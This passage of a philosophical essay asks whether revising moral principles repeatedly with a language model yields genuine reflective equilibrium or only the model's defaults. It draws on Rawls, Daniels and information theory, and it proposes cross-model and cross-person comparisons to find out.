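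Similar training could explain why competition adds so little variety. Parikh tested open models at successive stages of their training. Before any fine-tuning, they already ranked the 105 models' most popular answer above other common answers in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. Fine-tuning on example answers then made them give the popular answer more often. In one model, OLMo 3.1 32B, the popular answer's share rose from 23% to 54%, and later training changed it little. Companies that train on much the same text could therefore produce models with similar defaults without copying one another.

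The similarity isn't inevitable, since two versions of DeepSeek's V3 that grew out of the same base model had different most common answers in 40 of the 96 categories. Users can also ask for more variety, and Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably raised the measured diversity of answers. But when Parikh asked 44 models for an unusual fruit, 44% of the answers were "durian", so many people who ask for something different can still get the same unusual answer.

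None of this shows that models agree as closely about morality as they do about trees. When asked to name a virtue, the models gave their most common answer, "honesty", only 23% of the time, which made virtue one of the least concentrated categories. Wasson and colleagues provide more direct evidence from forced choices, in which four of five models ranked physical harm worst and disloyalty least bad. If that pattern extends to promises, someone who switched from one of those four models to another might still see her exception for grave harm turning into the main rule.

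### Other people

Users also talk to one another, which the trust matrix leaves out. Adding these conversations wouldn't prevent lock-in by itself. In those equations, extra trust between people can only bring a group closer to the threshold or leave it where it was, because it gives a belief more routes back to the person who started it. Conversation helps if it replaces some of people's trust in the model or brings in evidence that didn't pass through the model.

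A model's influence can also reach people who never use one. Yakura and colleagues simulated a network in which speakers copied words from their contacts, and one speaker never stopped using a particular word. The word spread much further when that speaker was a hub with many connections, like a chatbot, than when it was an ordinary speaker, and it reached speakers who had no direct contact with the hub.

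Suppose Nadia shows her latest principle to her brother. If he has thought about promises without using a model, he may ask why she dropped the words about life and health. But if he spent the same week revising his own principles with the same model, he may say he also arrived at "preventing serious harm comes first", and she could easily take his agreement for independent support.

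## What a stable set of principles shows about the person

Suppose Nadia, who began by upholding 80% of promises, has run the loop for eight rounds. The last three drafts were identical, she has no more edits, and the principle fits every verdict the model now works from. The principle may have stopped changing because the chain settled on the model's defaults and she ran out of objections, even though she could reasonably think she has reached reflective equilibrium.

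### What an equilibrium requires

Norman Daniels, who developed the method after Rawls, writes in his earlier entry for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that the beliefs in an equilibrium must be consistent and that some must also support or explain others. At the best equilibrium, the person no longer wants to revise any of these beliefs, because together they are more credible to her than the alternatives. Daniels does not require the equilibrium to last, since new considerations can always upset it. A person may therefore revise a principle she has considered carefully and leave unchanged, through many rounds, one she has never thought about.

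How the principle changed matters more than whether it has stopped changing. Carl Knight points out in the current entry of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that principles and theories can affect an equilibrium only if the person deliberating finds them convincing. In the principle-only version of the loop, a draft that Nadia accepts without much scrutiny affects the next round whether or not it convinced her. After enough such rounds, the principle and the implied verdicts will fit each other well, but only because the model derived each from the other.

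In wide equilibrium, the person also weighs background theories, such as an account of what promises are for. Daniels adds an independence constraint, under which a background theory adds support to a principle only if it rests on something other than the judgments that already support that principle. Suppose the model drafts "preventing serious harm comes first" and, when Nadia asks why, explains that promises exist to serve people's welfare. If the model inferred this theory from the same ten verdicts, it gives her no further reason to accept the draft.

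Beisbart, Betz and Brun, in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, turned the method into a formal model. As Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, summarize it, the model scores a person's position on three things:

- account, which is how well the theory fits her current commitments
- systematicity, which is how much the theory covers with how few principles
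- faithfulness, which is how close her current commitments are to her first ones

If Nadia reverses five of her ten verdicts to match a simpler principle, the account score can be perfect and the systematicity score may improve. Only the faithfulness score has to fall, and nobody can calculate it if the loop has discarded her first verdicts.

Daniels also distinguishes describing a moral outlook from justifying it. Rawls once compared the principles behind a person's judgments to the grammar behind a native speaker's sense of which sentences are well formed. A linguist who has worked out that grammar doesn't ask whether the speaker ought to have it, but people do ask whether someone ought to hold her moral principles, and Daniels thinks only wide equilibrium can help answer that. Nadia's final principle might therefore describe what she values, or it might be something she would be justified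 in believing. The case against trusting its stability is much stronger if the principle is read as a description of her values.

### The argument from the starting point

1. If a process would have given the same result whatever the person first judged, its result carries no information about those judgments.
2. A loop dominated by the model's prior gives the same result whatever the person first judged.
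3. Therefore, the fact that such a loop has settled is no evidence of the person's values.

When the loop involves chance, "the same result" has to mean that each possible result keeps the same probability from one round to the next, as in a Markov chain that has reached its stationary distribution.

The conclusion is about the person's values, but the premises are only about her first judgments. The argument therefore needs to assume that her values affect the result only through those judgments. They could also affect it through her approval of the final principle. If she would have approved anything, her approval is not evidence that the principle matches her values. But suppose she approves 95% of drafts that match her values and 80% of drafts that don't. Her approval then multiplies the odds of a match by 0.95 / 0.80, or about 1.2, which raises an even chance to 54%. This is weak evidence,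 and approving the same sentence three times adds little.

### How much of her first verdicts survives

The first premise can be stated precisely using mutual information, a measure from information theory. The mutual information between V and X, written I(V; X), is the average amount that learning one reduces uncertainty about the other. It is zero when V and X are independent. One bit is enough to settle a question with two equally likely answers.

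Let V be the person's first verdicts, X₁ the principle after one round and X₂ the principle after two. The information that both principles together carry about V can be added up in either order:

I(V; X₁, X₂) = I(V; X₁) + I(V; X₂ | X₁)

I(V; X₁, X₂) = I(V; X₂) + I(V; X₁ | X₂)

The vertical bar means "once we already know". If the second round reads nothing but X₁, then X₂ can tell us nothing about V that X₁ didn't, so the last term of the first line is zero. The last term of the second line can't be negative. It follows that

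I(V; X₂) ≤ I(V; X₁).

This is the data processing inequality, which applies at every later round and to the step from values to verdicts. If the loop gets information about her values only through her verdicts, no later principle can contain more information about her values than the verdicts do.

The earlier example of the strict and loose rules shows how fast the information can disappear. Suppose half of a group of people start with each rule, the model passes on one verdict per round, and everyone approves every draft:

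| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information about the person's first rule, in bits | 1 | 0.047 | 0.003 | 0.0002 |
| Chance of guessing her first rule from the current one | 100% | 62.5% | 53.1% | 50.8% |

After three rounds, a reader of the current rule can guess where the person started barely better than by tossing a coin. Each round carries forward only one verdict, and carrying forward more would slow the loss of information about the starting point.

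The inequality limits how much information about her can remain, but that amount need not fall. A loop that copied her principle word for word would lose nothing. The inequality does not hold across a round in which the model rereads her stored verdicts or she contributes something new, because information about her then comes from another source.

Information is also different from accuracy. When Nadia restored a quarter of each gap, her principle settled at 50%, well below her own 80%. An analyst who knew that the model's default was 30% and that her weight in the endpoint was 0.4 could still work backwards:

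30 + (50 − 30) / 0.4 = 80.

So the endpoint misstates her view, but her view can be recovered from it. An endpoint can also match a person's view without being evidence of it. Someone who had always thought that 30% of promises should stand would find the model's default exactly right, but the loop would have returned 30% to anyone who approved every draft.

### Agreement as a sign of truth

A process can be worth trusting because its result doesn't depend on where people start. Children who guess different answers to 17 × 6 will all get 102 once they work it out. You can't tell from that answer what each child guessed, but this isn't a flaw in the arithmetic. Similarly, if there are moral truths that don't depend on what anyone thinks, and people tend to find them by reflecting, then people who start with opposite verdicts should end up agreeing. Some philosophers, including David Brink,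 have combined reflective equilibrium with this kind of moral realism.

This objection counts against anyone who thinks a result must be bad if it doesn't depend on the first judgments. But a shared prior would also produce agreement, and if agreement is equally likely under either explanation, it isn't evidence for one over the other.

We also have reason to be surprised by easy agreement. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls seemed to think everyone might converge on one wide equilibrium. Daniels recounts that Rawls later gave up this idea because moral questions are complex and uncertain, and people's experiences differ. On that later view, Nadia and Tom could both reflect well, with full freedom, and still disagree about promises.

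Baumgaertner and Lassiter reached a similar result by simulating agents who start with a rule and meet cases one at a time. When a rule conflicts with an intuition about a case, an agent can ignore the intuition, postpone the case, change the rule, or tolerate a looser fit between the rule and its cases. The agents tended to diverge. They diverged less when they shared intuitions, initial rules and ways of handling conflicts, but even then they could still diverge. Baumgaertner and Lassiter suggest that when two people reach the same equilibrium, they may have made similar choices along the way, so their agreement need not reflect anything about the subject they were considering.

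A shared model could make those choices similar. Suppose that whenever a principle about promises conflicts with a verdict, the model widens the exception for harm and never proposes setting the case aside. Nadia and Tom may then converge because the model resolved every conflict the same way for both. Repeating the process with a model that resolves conflicts differently would help test this. If both models led to the same principle, the explanation that Nadia and Tom converged on the truth would gain some support. If the models led to different principles, at least one model would not be leading people to the truth, assuming there is a single truth.

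Even a true principle might not be Nadia's. If she is wrong about promises and the model's default is right, she may have good reason to adopt it. But if the loop returns that default to everyone, its output still doesn't show what she valued.

### The model's prior as evidence

A model learns from a great deal of human writing, including arguments about promises by people who thought about them much longer than Nadia has. Its prior could therefore be evidence worth combining with her ten verdicts.

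This defence has some statistical support. If Nadia's underlying rate is 80%, the share of promises she upholds in random sets of ten cases will typically vary by about 13 percentage points. If the Beta(3,7) prior accurately describes how underlying rates vary between people, those who uphold eight promises in ten would have an average underlying rate of 55%, because some of them have lower rates and happened to see cases that favoured promises. The model's first draft, at 55%, would then be the best estimate for someone if we knew only those ten verdicts.

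But this reasoning justifies using the prior only once. In the principle-only loop, the second round applies it again and lowers the expected rate to 42.5% without any new evidence about Nadia, and every later round repeats this mistake. If the prior is good evidence, the loop should combine it once with her original verdicts, as the original-judgments version does when it uses only those verdicts as evidence.

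The defence also assumes that the prior describes the right population. Some groups write far more of a model's training text than others, and developers then train the model further to behave in particular ways. If Nadia comes from a community that takes promises unusually seriously but writes little about them online, correcting her toward the average of the training text would make the estimate worse.

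A prior can also help by giving her reasons. If the model points out how it feels to be ill and alone, and she changes her verdict on the wedding because of it, her own judgment has changed the principle, as Rawls and Daniels intended. A new draft that gives promises less weight without explaining why leaves her with no reasons to evaluate.

Hesitant judgments are a harder case. Rawls would set them aside, but Knight describes someone with far-right commitments who still feels some appeal in equality and liberty. Leaving out her hesitant judgments would discard the part of her outlook most worth considering. A model inclined toward equality might build a principle around those judgments, and she might come to endorse it. The model's defaults would then have helped her in a way that a loop reproducing only her confident judgments would not. But the defaults would do harm if the model discouraged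 hesitant judgments that were better than her confident ones.

Checking a principle with a second model adds little if the two models learned from similar text. Suppose a model endorses a correct principle 70% of the time and an incorrect one 30% of the time, and that Nadia starts with even odds. One endorsement raises her confidence to 70%, and a second, independent one would raise it to 84%. But if the second model copies the first model's answer 80% of the time and answers independently otherwise, its agreement raises her confidence only to about 72%. Parikh found that rival models often give the same one-word answers, which is a reason to expect such overlap, though nobody has measured it for principles about promises.

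### The authority of first judgments

The argument from the starting point seems to assume that first judgments deserve to influence the result. Utilitarian critics of Rawls, including Richard Brandt and Richard Hare, denied this. They thought such judgments often come from upbringing, superstition and historical accident, and that making them coherent produces only a coherent fiction. Parents, teachers and religious leaders influenced what Nadia thinks of promises before any model did, so it may seem arbitrary to object only to the model's influence.

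Experiments support some of this doubt. Knight cites a 2015 study by Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman in which the order and framing of moral cases affected professional philosophers' judgments, and neither reflection nor expertise reduced the effect. If the order of the ten cases influenced Nadia's first verdicts, a principle that preserves all the information in those verdicts also preserves the effect of the order, which has nothing to do with her values.

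Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath raised a more general challenge in 2010. On the standard account, someone could calmly and confidently judge that killing at random is morally required, build a coherent set of beliefs around that judgment, and reach equilibrium. They concluded that the method should start only from judgments the person is justified in holding. *Reflective equilibrium is enough* defends the method without this restriction. Knight similarly argues that we can't decide which judgments are justified without the theories the method is supposed to assess. He compares the believer in random killing to a scientist unshakeably committed to creationism, who may follow every procedure and still reach unreasonable conclusions.

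Kelly and McGrath argue that coherence isn't enough to justify principles when the starting judgments are bad. If they are right, a perfectly faithful loop can still leave a person with principles she isn't justified in holding. But that doesn't support a loop dominated by the model's prior, because the prior can be bad too. Anyone who defends the model's defaults as a better starting point has to show that those defaults are justified.

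The comparison with teachers and culture is partly fair. Brandt wanted to correct people's desires with facts and logic alone, and Daniels replied that society influences desires as much as it influences moral judgments. No starting point is free of outside influence, so a method should at least expose those influences to criticism. Nadia can argue with her parents, and her other teachers probably disagreed with them. A model's influence is harder to criticize if she can't tell it from her own view, and a loop that overwrites her earlier verdicts removes the best evidence of the difference.

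The philosopher T. M. Scanlon offers a way to criticize a stable set of principles. When two people reach different equilibria, he proposes that they trace where they diverged, whether in their first judgments, later adjustments or the principles they considered, and ask which decisions they would still make. Nadia could do this with her own record. If she sees that "serious harm" replaced "grave harm to life or health" in round two and can't think of a reason for the change, she can undo it. If she remembers being persuaded and still thinks the reason is good, she has some grounds for keeping the new wording, wherever it came from.

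Elgin favours first judgments because a person can make a set of beliefs coherent by ignoring whatever conflicts with it, and first judgments tie the set to something outside itself. The same reason supports keeping the record.

### Two comparisons

Researchers could find out how much a stable result owes to the person by comparing it across models and across people. In one comparison, the same person runs the loop with several models. In the other, several people run it with the same model. With the numbers from the earlier examples, in which Nadia and Tom each restore a quarter of every gap and each model has a pull of one half, the final principles would be:

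| | Model with a default of 30% | Model with a default of 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Nadia (first verdicts 80%) | 50% | 68% |
| Tom (first verdicts 40%) | 34% | 52% |

Nadia and Tom started 40 points apart and ended 16 points apart with either model, so the person's weight is 16 / 40 = 0.4. The models' defaults differ by 30 points, and switching models changes each person's result by 18 points, so the model's weight is 18 / 30 = 0.6.

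Real principles won't give such clean numbers, but the comparisons can still come out in four ways:

| Same person, different models | Different people, same model | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Results agree | Results differ | The result depends on the person |
| Results differ | Results agree | The result depends on the model |
| Results differ | Results differ | It depends on both, or on chance |
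| Results agree | Results agree | Shared defaults, shared values or a common truth |

If each person gets the same principle from every model and different people get different principles, the principles must carry information about the person, but they could still be inaccurate. Two models that both had a default of 30% would each give Nadia 50% and Tom 34%, which fits this pattern even though Nadia's principle is 30 points from her first verdicts. Comparing her principle with verdicts she makes on new cases without a model would reveal the error. Everyone should also judge the same first cases, since otherwise the differences between people might come from the cases.

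If people began with clearly different views, and the results change with the model but not with the person, the argument from the starting point applies almost directly. Truth is a poor explanation for these results, because the models contradict one another and at most one could be right. If Nadia had used a different model, she could have ended up with a different but equally stable principle.

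Differences in both comparisons are ambiguous until the researchers know how much results vary by chance. A model that samples its drafts could give Nadia different principles in two runs from the same verdicts. Each person would therefore need several runs with each model, and only differences larger than those between repeated runs would count as effects of the person or the model. Across repeated sessions, Nadia may also bring what she learned from one model to her work with the next, so researchers could vary the order of the models, leave several days between sessions and start each session from the same stored verdicts.

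Agreement in both comparisons is the hardest pattern to interpret. The models may share defaults, the people may have had similar values from the start, or reflection may have led everyone to the same truth. Choosing people whose first verdicts conflict would rule out the second explanation. To separate the other two, researchers could add a model trained to favour keeping promises and a group who reflect on the same cases without a model. If the trained model produced a different principle, or the people without a model kept disagreeing, shared defaults would be the better explanation. If everyone still agreed, the case for a common truth would be stronger, although a shared culture could also explain the agreement.
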